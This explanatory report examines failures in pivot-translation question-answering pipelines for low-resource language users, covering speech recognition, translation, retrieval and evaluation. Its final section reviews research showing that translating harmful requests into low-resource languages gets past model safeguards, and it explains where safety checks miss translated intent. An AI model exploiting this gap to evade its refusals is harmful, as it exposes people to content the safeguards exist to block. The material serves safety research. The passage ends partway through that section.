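# Safety and faithfulness failures in pivot-translation pipelines for low-resource language users

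## What a pivot-translation pipeline is and who relies on one

A pivot-translation pipeline is a question-answering system that receives a question in one language, finds and writes the answer in another, and translates that answer back. The language in the middle, the pivot, is usually English. Charities, government bodies and health researchers build such systems for speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text, and especially little text paired with translations, for training language technology. Even widely spoken languages can be low-resource. Chichewa is the native language of about half of Malawi's 20 million people, yet developers have relatively little Chichewa data for training language models or speech recognisers, according to NVIDIA's *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers*. The alternative design is direct answering, in which one model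 reads the question and replies in the user's own language, with no translation steps.

### Jugalbandi in 2023 and now

Jugalbandi, an Indian assistant on the messaging service WhatsApp, has every step of the design. India has roughly 20,000 government programmes, information about them is usually in English, and 11% of the population speaks English. OpenNyAI, a collaborative of lawyers and technologists, built the assistant with partners that included Microsoft and AI4Bharat, an open-source language centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Volunteers introduced it to the village of Biwan, south of New Delhi, in April 2023. It soon covered 171 programmes and ten of India's 22 official languages, as Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* recounts. In that version a question went through five steps:

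1. The villager sends a text or a voice note. A speech recognition model transcribes the voice note.
2. A translation model turns the text into English (inbound translation).
3. One of OpenAI's GPT models, running on Microsoft's cloud, retrieves information on the relevant programme and writes an answer.
4. A translation model puts the answer into Hindi or another Indian language (outbound translation).
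5. A speech synthesis model reads the answer aloud, and WhatsApp delivers it.

Vandna, an 18-year-old student in Biwan, typed a question to Jugalbandi in Hindi, asking which scholarships she could get. It returned a list, and when she picked one, it gave her the eligibility rules and the documents she would need. Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, supplied the translation. The speech recogniser was IndicWav2Vec and the inbound translator was IndicTrans, according to *Making Government Multilingual*.

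Step 3 is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and a language model writes the answer from the results. Prathamesh Kalamkar, a data scientist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, explained that the team copied programme descriptions from a government website and converted them into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts mean similar things. The software then looked for the descriptions closest to the question. A keyword search would often have failed because villagers and officials use different words for the same benefit. The assistant offered perhaps five programmes with a one-line summary of each, asked which one the user wanted, and went into detail on that one. The engineers also instructed the model to say it did not know when a question fell outside its documents. These controls work on the English text in the middle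 of the chain, so they cannot establish that the English question is the one the villager asked.

Errors can enter before translation starts. Gram Vaani, a social enterprise whose volunteers tried out Jugalbandi, uses automatic transcription and matching on its own phone service. In a case study by the mobile operators' association GSMA (2024), Gram Vaani said the software was only 70% accurate in Hindi. Human moderators corrected the Hindi, and Gram Vaani did not use the software in its other languages because of the error rate. The figure is Gram Vaani's own estimate for a service other than Jugalbandi, but it gives some idea of the difficulty, because Hindi has far more digital text than most Indian languages.

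The developers of Jugalbandi have marked the code for the 2023 version as deprecated. Their old repository page, OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi*, directs anyone building a production system to its successor, Jugalbandi Manager, which dates from February 2024 according to RepositoryStats' *OpenNyAI / Jugalbandi-Manager*. OpenNyAI describes the Manager as a general chatbot platform for text and voice, with Bhashini speech models built in and Microsoft's as a fallback. Organisations use it to build their own assistants. A companion tool, Jugalbandi Studio, can add payments, electronic signatures and form filling, according to Gupta and Banerjee's *AI, Justice, and the Ecosystem Approach*. It is unclear whether the original assistant for government programmes still answers messages.

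In November 2026, Bhashini's operators demonstrated voice entry of clinical histories and discharge instructions at one Indian hospital. At another, they demonstrated speech technology for conversations between doctors and patients across languages (IANS, *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions*, 2026). Neither use is a question-answering pipeline, but the same translation layer now handles text where a mistake can do more harm. Vinod Sankaranarayanan, also of Thoughtworks, said that a wrong answer from Jugalbandi about a benefit wastes perhaps a few hours. A state police official had asked for a version to help women and girls facing harassment, and Sankaranarayanan said a wrong answer there could be a matter of life and death.

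### The chain as a formula

Leaving out the speech steps, the pipeline is a composition of functions:

$$\text{answer} = T_{\text{out}}\big(G(T_{\text{in}}(q),\ R(T_{\text{in}}(q)))\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question in the user's language, as typed or as transcribed by the speech recogniser. Inbound translation, $T_{\text{in}}$, turns it into the English question $T_{\text{in}}(q)$. Retrieval, $R$, searches with that question and returns the set of passages $R(T_{\text{in}}(q))$. In generation, $G$, the language model uses the English question and the passages to write an English answer. Outbound translation, $T_{\text{out}}$, turns that answer into the user's language.

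Only the inbound translation step, $T_{\text{in}}$, receives the original question $q$. The search and the model both receive the English version. If inbound translation turns a question about a goat into one about a sheep, the search returns passages about sheep, the model writes a well-supported answer about sheep, and nothing in the English part of the chain looks wrong.

The user sees $q$ and the final answer, but not the English question, the passages or the English answer, which most users could not read anyway. Someone who sends a voice note may not even see the transcript.

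Small losses also compound. If speech recognition, inbound translation, search-and-answer and outbound translation each kept the meaning 95% of the time, independently of one another, about 81% of questions would keep their meaning through all four steps ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$). The 95% figure is hypothetical. Real steps fail at different rates, and a sentence that is hard for one step is often hard for the next.

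### Why builders go through English

The simplest reason to use a pivot-translation pipeline is that the documents are in English. If a programme's rules are published only in English, a Hindi speaker who wants to read them needs a translation, and the pipeline makes one on demand.

Language models have also been stronger in English. Huang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism*, trace the weakness in other languages to training data that are very uneven in amount and quality. Biru, Gemechu and colleagues (2026), in *AFP assistant*, still found a gap when they compared four models for an Ethiopian polio chatbot. All four were close to perfect in English and weaker in Amharic and Afaan Oromo. The size of the drop varied widely. Llama 3.1 did poorly in both languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined least. The test had five questions per language,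 so it can show little more than the direction of the difference. The team then built a system on Gemini that answers directly, with source material in the local languages, so weaker performance outside English does not require developers to use a pivot design.

Cost is another reason to use a pivot pipeline. A project in Rwanda planned to connect GPT-4 to Mbaza, an English–Kinyarwanda translation model, to support community health workers dealing with malnutrition. The Gates Foundation's *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages* explains that training a language model for a relatively small language is too expensive for a poor country, and that attaching a translator to an existing model avoids this expense. In this plan, GPT-4 itself serves as the store of knowledge, so the formula has no $R$ and the answer depends on what the model learned in training.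 The project does not appear to have published results.

A chain of separate parts is also easy to upgrade. Gupta and Banerjee present this as a strength of Jugalbandi, since an organisation can replace its language model, translator or privacy filter. Rathi and Banerjee, in *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, count the resulting dependence on outside suppliers among the project's main strategic problems. Replacing parts also complicates safety testing, because a test covers one combination of parts and its result may no longer hold once somebody changes the translator.

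### Other systems, and one that only looks similar

Malawi's Ulangizi ("advisor" in Chichewa) answers farmers' questions over WhatsApp. The charity Opportunity International launched it after Cyclone Freddy destroyed crops in 2023. Two of its technology suppliers, Microsoft and NVIDIA, confirm that it works through English. Microsoft's *An advisor in their pocket* describes how software converts speech to text and then translates the question into English. According to NVIDIA, in 2024 the system then searched a 450-page production manual from the Ministry of Agriculture, and a language model put the result into Chichewa or English, with links to the source. The two companies name different speech models, possibly because the developers replace components regularly. A three-month pilot drew more than 4,000 questions in Chichewa and English, and in 2025 the charity launched a successor, FarmerAI,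 as Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Farmers in Malawi spark next chapter of AI innovation across Africa* (2025) reports.

Many of the people who depend on Ulangizi never use it themselves. About 30% of Malawians cannot read or write, and few farmers own a smartphone, so Opportunity International trains local agents who carry the phone and pass on the advice. Microsoft says these agents support 100,000 households. For these households, the agent's retelling is an additional step after $T_{\text{out}}$ that the formula does not include.

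Some pipelines have no generative model between the two translation steps. *Development and testing of a multi-lingual Natural Language Processing-based deep learning system* describes DR-COVID, a pandemic chatbot published in 2023. It used Google Translate to turn questions in nine widely spoken languages into English, picked the closest match from a set of prepared English answers, and translated that answer back with Google Translate. The retrieval step could not make up facts, but either translation step could still change them.

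*A Bi-lingual chatbot implementation for pandemic response using the transformer-based approach* (Atwine, Jjingo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for Luganda, a major language of Uganda. It looks similar to DR-COVID to a user, but it doesn't translate anything through English while the user waits for a reply. A classifier identifies what a Luganda question is asking, and the chatbot returns a Luganda answer that the team prepared in advance. The team contrasts this with designs that translate the query and then the response, which can introduce errors at each step. The drawback is that the chatbot recognises only about 400 kinds of factual question in Luganda. It made almost no errors on those, but some test questions may have been close paraphrases of training questions, which would make the chatbot look more accurate than it is. It misread about 41% of small-talk messages in Luganda,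 against 12% in English.

### What a translated answer has to keep

Suppose a farmer asks how to get rid of armyworm in maize. The English answer is that a certain spray will probably kill the worms, that the farmer must not use it in the two weeks before harvest, and that the farmer should see the agricultural extension officer if the worms return. "Probably" is a hedge, meaning wording that signals uncertainty. The two-week rule is a caveat, meaning a limit, condition or warning attached to an answer. The advice to see the officer is a referral, which sends the user to a particular person or service.

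Faithfulness is how well the final answer preserves the meaning of the question, the retrieved documents and the English answer, including their degree of certainty. If the Chichewa reply omits the hedge and states that the spray will kill the worms, it is unfaithful even though it names the right product and pest.

A refusal is a deliberate decision not to help with a request judged harmful, for example when a user asks how to poison a neighbour's cattle and the assistant declines. If inbound translation garbles a harmless question about cattle feed and the assistant replies that it cannot help, that is a breakdown in understanding, not a refusal, even though the two replies may look identical to the user. Jugalbandi's "I don't know" reply to questions outside its documents is not a refusal in this sense either.

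### The translators, and how developers score them

Two kinds of software do the translating. Dedicated translation models such as IndicTrans learn from pairs of sentences and do nothing else. In the usual arrangement, which Huang and colleagues describe, a marker for the target language goes in front of the source sentence $x$, and the model builds the translation $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

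$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Each token depends on the source sentence and on the tokens already written. The formula doesn't give "not" more weight than any other word. A general language model can also translate when instructed to, and Ulangizi uses one to translate back into Chichewa. Such a model can follow further instructions, such as to prefer everyday words, but it can also do something other than translate, such as answer a question it was supposed to translate.

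Developers usually score translations automatically against a human reference translation. BLEU, the best-known metric, calculates the proportions of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. ChrF similarly compares sequences of characters, which suits languages that build long words out of many parts. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human judges' ratings.

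If the reference is "Do not spray the maize in the two weeks before harvest" and the output lacks only the word "not", the proportions of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 10/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. The length penalty is about 0.90, and the sentence scores 82 out of 100. A correct paraphrase, "Never spray your maize during the last fortnight before you harvest it", shares no two-word sequence with the reference and scores zero, or a little more with the usual smoothing.

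COMET may well lower the score more for the missing "not", but developers mostly report an average over a whole test set. On 1,000 sentences scored from 0 to 1, one sentence that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the average by only 0.0005, yet a farmer who acts on that sentence sprays just before harvest. A mistake that could cause harm if the reader acted on it is a critical error, and an average score does not show how many of these a system makes. A live system also has no reference translation to score against, so its developers need other checks, such as back-translation or quality estimation. The Rwandan team planned to evaluate its tool for health workers by the quality of its translations, but the tool could get a good average and still drop a "not" from the advice for a malnourished child.

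## How a question changes on its way into English and into the search

A spoken question can change in speech recognition, in translation and in the search, all before a language model starts writing an answer.

### Losses in speech recognition

In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026) tested the speech recogniser MMS-1B-FL102 on medical Hausa. Ten speakers from six northern Nigerian states read out 25 sentences that two doctors had checked. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was 29.56%. The recogniser did much worse on some of the most important words, missing 48% of the terms for medicines and treatments and 57% of the terms for parts of the body. It missed only 20% of the terms for symptoms and conditions.

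The researchers then built a small statistical model of which words tend to follow one another in Hausa health news and added it to the recogniser. The word error rate fell to 23.55% and the share of missed medicine terms to 31%, but the recogniser still missed 57.5% of the terms for body parts. A model built from general Hausa text cut the word error rate almost as far, to 23.96%, so the medical content of the text added little.

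Short everyday health phrases had the highest word error rate, 41%, compared with 27% for long, dense medical sentences. This is worrying for a question-answering service, where many messages are short. The speakers were reading aloud in quiet rooms, and a worried parent talking into a phone outdoors would probably be harder to transcribe. Ten speakers are too few to compare dialects.

Only 6.9% of characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. But a small error can still produce a different word, and *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes single-character errors that changed the meaning of a question. The damage was about the same whichever language model answered, which suggests that a stronger model cannot restore what the transcript has lost. Adding a disclaimer to the model's instructions didn't reliably help either.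 The share of exactly correct answers went from 65.5% to 64.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 51.6% to 48.2% for SOLAR-10.7B, and from 68.4% to 69.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The test used synthetic speech with added noise.

In tone languages, two written words may differ only by a mark above or below a letter. Yoruba *ọkọ*, *ọkọ́* and *ọkọ̀* mean husband, hoe and vehicle. *WaxalNet* (2026), a study of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, includes a sample report on Yoruba that the team used to brief its native-speaker reviewers. The report lists tone marks as a major weakness of all three speech recognisers tested, and notes that none of them smoothly handled the switches into English and Pidgin that are frequent in Yoruba conversation.

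People also correct themselves mid-sentence. Suppose a father says, "I gave her two, no, three tablets. Is that too many?" A system can safely drop "two, no", but dropping "no, three" changes the dose. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, put hesitations and false starts back into cleaned transcripts of English phone calls and had four models translate them into eight languages. Fillers such as "uh" made no measurable difference to estimated translation quality. False starts and self-corrections lowered it by about 3 to 4 points on COMET-Kiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. In a separate check of four speech translation systems, human annotators marked 1,098 places where a system had left out a hesitation or correction and 446 where it had mistranslated or added one. These tests ran from English into other languages,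 the opposite of inbound translation, so the size of the effect may differ for a Hausa or Telugu question.

### Losses in translation

Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, separated the damage done by speech recognition from that done by translation. They collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions from Telugu YouTube channels and gave them in several forms to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to answer. There was no document search, so the test covers inbound translation and the model's own knowledge. Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5, and on a sample that people graded too, its grades correlated closely with theirs (0.86).

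| What Gemini received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| English text translated by people | 3.52 |
| Telugu transcript from a recogniser | 3.40 or 3.09, depending on the recogniser |
| Telugu audio | 3.28 |
| English machine translation of the correct Telugu text (Seamless translator) | 2.74 |
| English machine translation of a transcript | 2.44 to 2.80, depending on the recogniser and translator |

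Gemini's score fell by 0.11 points with human translation and by 0.89 points with machine translation. Gemini could answer nearly as well in English as in Telugu, so most of the larger drop came from machine translation errors rather than the change of language.

One question was what causes ringworm. The recogniser replaced the Telugu word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, so the transcript read something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Gemini answered "heat", but the right answer was a fungus. Another question was what the state fruit of Telangana is. Given the audio, Gemini named a festival, because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike.

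A question can also lose part of its meaning in a correct translation. When asked in Telugu for "our country's first satellite", Gemini named the Indian satellite Aryabhata, but when given a human's English translation of the question, it named Sputnik. The translation kept the word "our" but lost the Telugu, which had indicated the country. Pronouns can also change in translation, as in an asylum case where "I" became "we".

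In *Cost-Performance Optimization for Processing Low-Resource Language Tasks Using Commercial LLMs*, Nag, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) counted the distinct words in Indian-language texts before and after translation into English. The count fell for most languages, whether GPT-4 or the open-source IndicTrans2 did the translating. It rose only for Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi, and fell furthest for the languages of southern India. The researchers call the drop a potential loss of information.

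The drop in the number of distinct words is weak evidence that translation loses meaning. Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam attach endings to a noun where English uses a separate word such as "in" or "to", so one noun can appear as several distinct words. English repeats the same small words, so the count would fall even in a perfect translation. Hindi and Urdu also use separate small words, which may be why their counts rose instead. GPT-4 also did better on some tasks after translation. Its average accuracy at deciding whether one sentence followed from another rose from 64.7% in the original languages to 71.0% with IndicTrans2.

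Another of their tasks comes closer to testing negation. GPT-4 had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, and the example pair differs only by the word "not". Average accuracy across ten languages fell from 83.6% to 80.5% after translation with IndicTrans2. In Hindi it fell from 96.7% to 89.2%, while in Assamese it rose from 78.7% to 83.4%. Other pairs may differ in other ways, so these figures don't measure errors on negation alone.

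Translation can also easily lose tone and degree. A Hindi product review in the same study complained that a machine's capacity was *bahut adhik* (which can mean "far too much") for a small room and ended sarcastically with "Take all my money!!!" The English translation rendered the phrase as "quite a lot". GPT-4 correctly labelled the Hindi review negative but labelled the English version positive. Translation could similarly weaken a question about whether a dose is far too much.

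Mixing languages causes errors in writing as well as in speech. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025), a model translated the English acronym BRO in a Telugu claim as "brother". Real patients routinely mix languages in writing too. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024) uses questions from people awaiting cataract surgery at a hospital in urban India, including some that mix languages and some in Indian languages spelled with Roman letters. The hospital's chatbot transcribed and translated these questions where necessary, and GPT-4 drafted answers from a document collection for doctors to check. The researchers kept only questions whose draft answer a doctor had approved without changes, which gave them reliable reference answers but also removed many of the questions that the translator or speech recogniser had got wrong.

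In the pilot of *ASHABot* (2024), an assistant for community health workers in India, workers asked 374 questions. The assistant gave 273 accurate and complete answers, 17 accurate but incomplete ones and 9 inaccurate ones, and it replied "I don't know" 75 times. Transcription and translation errors caused most of the "I don't know" replies. These replies are among the safer results of a garbled question, because the user at least knows that something went wrong. The developers later began sending the software's transcript of the question with these replies, so that health workers could check it.

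### How one wrong word misdirects the search

A garbled question that matches nothing may produce an "I don't know". A fluent question with one wrong word can match a lot of documents. Most of the systems below search by comparing vectors, as Jugalbandi did, and keep the closest passages. With $\tilde q = T_{\text{in}}(q)$ for the English question, the search returns

$$R(\tilde q) = \underset{d}{\text{top-}k}\ \ h_{\tilde q}^{\top} h_d$$

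where $h_{\tilde q}$ is the vector of the English question, $h_d$ is the vector of passage $d$, and $k$ is the number of passages to keep. Many systems then use a second model, a reranker, which reads the question alongside each passage and sorts them again. The reranker also works from $\tilde q$. If $\tilde q$ contains the wrong disease, the reranker moves the best passages about the wrong disease to the top.

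Here is an invented example. A mother types in Telugu, "My daughter has ringworm on her arm. Which cream should I use?"

1. Inbound translation turns "ringworm" into "eczema", another itchy skin condition. The English question is otherwise perfect.
2. The search returns five leaflets about eczema in children. They are accurate and up to date. A leaflet about ringworm comes eighth, and the model never receives it.
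3. The model writes that a mild steroid cream such as hydrocortisone usually calms eczema. Every statement in the answer has support in the leaflets.
4. Outbound translation turns "eczema" into the word the mother typed, repeating the first mistake in reverse. She reads that a steroid cream will treat her daughter's ringworm.

Ringworm is a fungal infection that needs an antifungal medicine, and a steroid cream on its own can make it worse. The English answer is faithful to the documents, so software that compares the two would pass it. The mother can't spot the mistake either, because the reply uses her own word for the disease.

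Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, report a Spanish question that asked who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar". The correct answer was Mozart. *Campanita* is also the Spanish name of the fairy in *Peter Pan*, and Google Translate produced "Who wrote variations of Tinkerbell of the Place?" The search then returned three passages about Tinker Bell, one about "Jingle Bells" and one about J. M. Barrie, the author of *Peter Pan*. The answer "J. M. Barrie" would have been faithful to these passages but wrong.

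Names are a particular weakness because searches often depend on them. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tested questions in Nigerian-accented speech that required facts from more than one document, with no translation step. When the recogniser got fewer than 5% of the words wrong, the answers hardly ever got worse. When it got at least 20% wrong, answers got worse for 25.2% of questions with a simple search and 37.8% with the most elaborate one. Damaged names were the main cause. The elaborate method searches in several rounds, and a wrong name in the first can make later rounds search for the wrong person or place. The 29.56% average for Hausa medical sentences is well above 20%, but the effect could differ for another language and kind of question.

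### Translating the question, the documents or neither

A pipeline can search with the original question instead of translating it first, because multilingual embedding models, which produce the vectors, can place a Thai question close to an English passage about the same thing. The pipeline can then translate the passages it finds or give them to the language model untranslated.

XOR QA has been a standard test of this problem since 2021. It has about 40,000 questions in seven languages, with answers in Wikipedia either in the language of the question or in English. AfriQA (2023) extended the task to ten African languages. Newer experiments use general language models with no special training for the task.

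Ranaldi and colleagues compared the designs using three models and Wikipedia. The table shows their results for the lower-resource languages in MKQA, a set of English questions translated into other languages. Scores are character 3-gram recall, the percentage of three-letter sequences in the correct answer that also occur in the model's answer. This measure gives partial credit when a model spells a foreign name differently.

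| Design | GPT-4o | Command-R (35B) | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 30.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| Translate the question, search English | 38.3 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Search only the user's language | 38.0 | 35.1 | 33.5 |
| Search many languages | 45.4 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| Search many languages, translate the passages into English | 47.9 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

Translating the question, as a pivot-translation pipeline does, was one of the weakest designs. It helped GPT-4o, but Command-R and Llama did slightly worse with it than with no documents. A better translator made little difference. GPT-4o's average score across all the MKQA languages, on a stricter measure, rose from 46.5 to 48.3 when GPT-4o replaced Google Translate as the translator. Searching many languages and translating the passages with Google Translate scored 60.4.

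Unlike the pivot design, the best design leaves the question in its original language and searches a bigger collection, but the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Translating passages should be safer than translating the question, because a passage gives the translator more context than a seven-word question does. A mistake in one passage out of five may also do little harm, while a mistake in the question affects all five. However, translating passages means translating more text for every question. The languages tested include Thai, Finnish and Telugu but none from sub-Saharan Africa, and the models date from 2024.

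Translating documents can also make a model's answers much worse. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Languages are Equal*, wrote 197 documents about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory, and produced them in eight languages. Qwen2-7B scored 79.21 on the Arabic version by character 3-gram recall. After GPT-4o translated the Arabic documents, questions and answers into English, the same model scored 42.46. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 32.65 to 27.91. The researchers suspect that the translator misread key names. Invented names are unusually hard to translate consistently because they have no standard English spelling, so they may be spelled differently in the question and the document. That may be why translation did so much more harm here than with Wikipedia. The names of villages, clinics and local medicines could cause the same problem.

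*Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2026) tested nine models on 125 multiple-choice questions based on Spanish medical exams, each asked in six languages, including Basque and Kazakh. Without documents, average accuracy was 55.6% in Basque and 54.4% in Kazakh, compared with 72.7% in English. Giving the models ten English web documents per question raised accuracy to 68.2% in Basque and 66.9% in Kazakh. Five English documents and five in the language of the question raised it further, to roughly the level of Spanish, French and Italian. For those three larger languages, English documents alone worked best.

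*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) found that search was a major bottleneck in mixed Arabic and English collections, including a legal one, when the question and the right document were in different languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, bypassed the search by giving four small models a passage that contained the answer. The models were good at finding the answer in a foreign-language passage, but much worse at writing it in the language of the question. Adding irrelevant passages made the answers worse, whatever language those passages were in.

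Several newer designs try to manage the mixture:

- *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) describes a system that translates foreign passages into the user's language, has a language model rate each translation, and attaches the rating to the passage. The answering model can then give less weight to a doubtful translation.
- Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to search in several languages and to cope with sources that conflict.
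- Qi and Chen (2026), in *CroSearch-R1*, also use reinforcement learning, and their model searches in several rounds. They argue that simply placing passages in different languages side by side may not help, because the passages can disagree.

A smaller change is to keep the pipeline but give the model the original question as well as the translation. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024), about a chatbot at an Indian eye hospital, recommends this. The ASHABot team tried it and saw little benefit. GPT-4 replied "I don't know" 32 times with the Hindi question, 35 times with the English translation and 32 times with both. If the speech recogniser made a mistake, the original-language text contains it too.

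### What an English collection leaves out

Even if the translator makes no mistakes and the search finds the best leaflet in the collection, the mother who asked about ringworm might get a British leaflet that recommends a product her local pharmacy doesn't sell. Countries choose different first-line drugs for malaria, and the notice a landlord must give a tenant depends on local law. The emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 in India, so a perfect Telugu translation of an American page will give an Indian reader the wrong number.

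The satellite question is a milder case. Gemini already had information about Aryabhata, so a note that the user is in India would probably have been enough. Such a note can't supply a treatment guideline that is missing from both the collection and the model's training data.

Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, measured how the choice of search collection affects answers when the questions are not translated. Command-R answered the same questions using either English Wikipedia or Wikipedia in the question's language. The scores are character 3-gram recall.

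| Language | XOR QA: English Wikipedia | XOR QA: own-language Wikipedia | MKQA: English Wikipedia | MKQA: own-language Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 52.9 | 65.5 | 45.9 | 36.3 |
| Finnish | 45.2 | 58.9 | 55.8 | 45.2 |
| Korean | 33.4 | 40.8 | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Russian | 53.9 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |

English Wikipedia is the better source for answering the MKQA questions, which English speakers wrote. But for the XOR QA questions, which come from speakers of each tested language, Wikipedia in that language is better by 7 to 14 points. A developer who tests an assistant on translated English questions will therefore underestimate how much is missing from an English collection.

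The local collection may be nearly empty, though. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza searched Wikipedia for passages containing the answers to questions translated from English. For 88% of the Khmer questions in MKQA and 91% of the Yoruba questions in another set, they found such passages only in other languages. They checked the top 30 results in each language for the exact wording of the answer, so they may have missed some. Because the questions came from English, the figures also don't measure how often Khmer or Yoruba speakers could find answers to their own questions in their language's Wikipedia. Access to specialist sources is also uneven. In the medical searches by Yeginbergen and colleagues, 18.8% of the English results came from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and 11.2% from Wikipedia. In the other languages, less than 0.03% came from these sources.

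In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered questions about the day's news for 14 days. On the Hindi questions they made 31 errors a day out of 150, about twice as many as for any other region. The models wrote fluent Hindi and understood the questions. The errors mostly occurred because they failed to find the Hindi article and answered confidently from an English one on the same subject with different details. The study describes the results as "globally plausible but locally wrong". Models from four different companies made similar substitutions, which suggests that the problem lies in multilingual search rather than in any one model. Part of the gap arose because the Hindi questions were more often about local matters, transport and education, topics on which the models also did badly in other regions.

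These experiments used Wikipedia facts and news stories rather than the health and legal information at stake here. None of them checked answers against a country's treatment guidelines, laws or list of clinics, so they show that the mismatch exists but not how often it would mislead a patient or a tenant.

A collection of English documents can still be local. Jugalbandi used descriptions of Indian government programmes, and Ulangizi used a manual from Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture. Choosing such documents resolves most of the mismatch but does not address translation errors. Local documents can also be wrong. In the ASHABot pilot, three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

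## How translation changes what gets refused

An assistant also has to decide whether to answer at all. The language model may decline because its developers trained it to, or a separate classifier, called a guard model, may label the request or answer unsafe and block it. Either model can fail by letting the assistant help someone do harm or by turning away a harmless question, such as when a mother asks how many painkillers would be dangerous for a toddler.

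### Four places for a safety check

A developer can check the text at any of four points in the chain.

| Text the check reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Original question | Harm in a language, spelling or idiom that the checker knows poorly |
| English question | A harmful intention that inbound translation dropped |
| English answer | Mistakes that outbound translation adds later, and harm that depends on who is asking |
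| Final answer | Harm in a language that the checker knows poorly |

Suppose a farmer asks in Chichewa how to kill the ticks on a neighbour's cattle. If the translation into English omits the ticks, the question becomes how to kill the neighbour's cattle, and a safety check on the English version will refuse it. A check on the original question would let it through, provided the checker handles Chichewa well enough.

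The opposite mistake often does little damage. If a request to kill the cattle turns into an English question about ticks, it passes the check, but the model then writes about ticks. A translation is more dangerous when it keeps the practical question but loses the intention. For example, a user might ask about the dose of a sleeping medicine and mention a plan to give it to another person secretly. If the translator drops the plan, the model receives an ordinary question about doses and answers it. Only a check on the original question could catch the plan.

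### Checks that read the original language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English but on 79% after translation into low-resource languages.

A model that doesn't refuse does not always give a harmful answer, though. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open models from 2024 the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali that a native speaker had checked. Each model also had an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

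| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in Somali | Unclear reply in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Most of the replies that replaced refusals were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya helped with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, where it helped with 17. Of the 30 Somali replies that counted as help, only nine were coherent passages of Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which was also the best of the four models at answering harmless Somali questions. A model with better Somali would refuse some of the requests that got unclear replies and give usable harmful answers to others, but the test can't measure the proportion.

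The gap was much smaller in a Singapore-led joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and no language fell more than about 10–15% below English. These models were larger than Dahir's, and most of the languages have far more digital text than Somali.

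English was not always the safest language. On requests for private information, the two models gave acceptable replies about 8 and 14 percentage points less often in English than in the best other language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in one category of harm, so a developer can't infer one model's safety in Swahili from another's. The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few annotators per language, so small differences between languages may be noise.

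Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for an explanation inside models with 7–8 billion parameters. When a model reads a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The team averaged these states over harmful English requests, and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which harmful English content moves the model's state, and earlier research has linked this direction to refusal. They calculated the same difference, $r_{\ell}$, for Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili, and then measured how much of the English signal remained:

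$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

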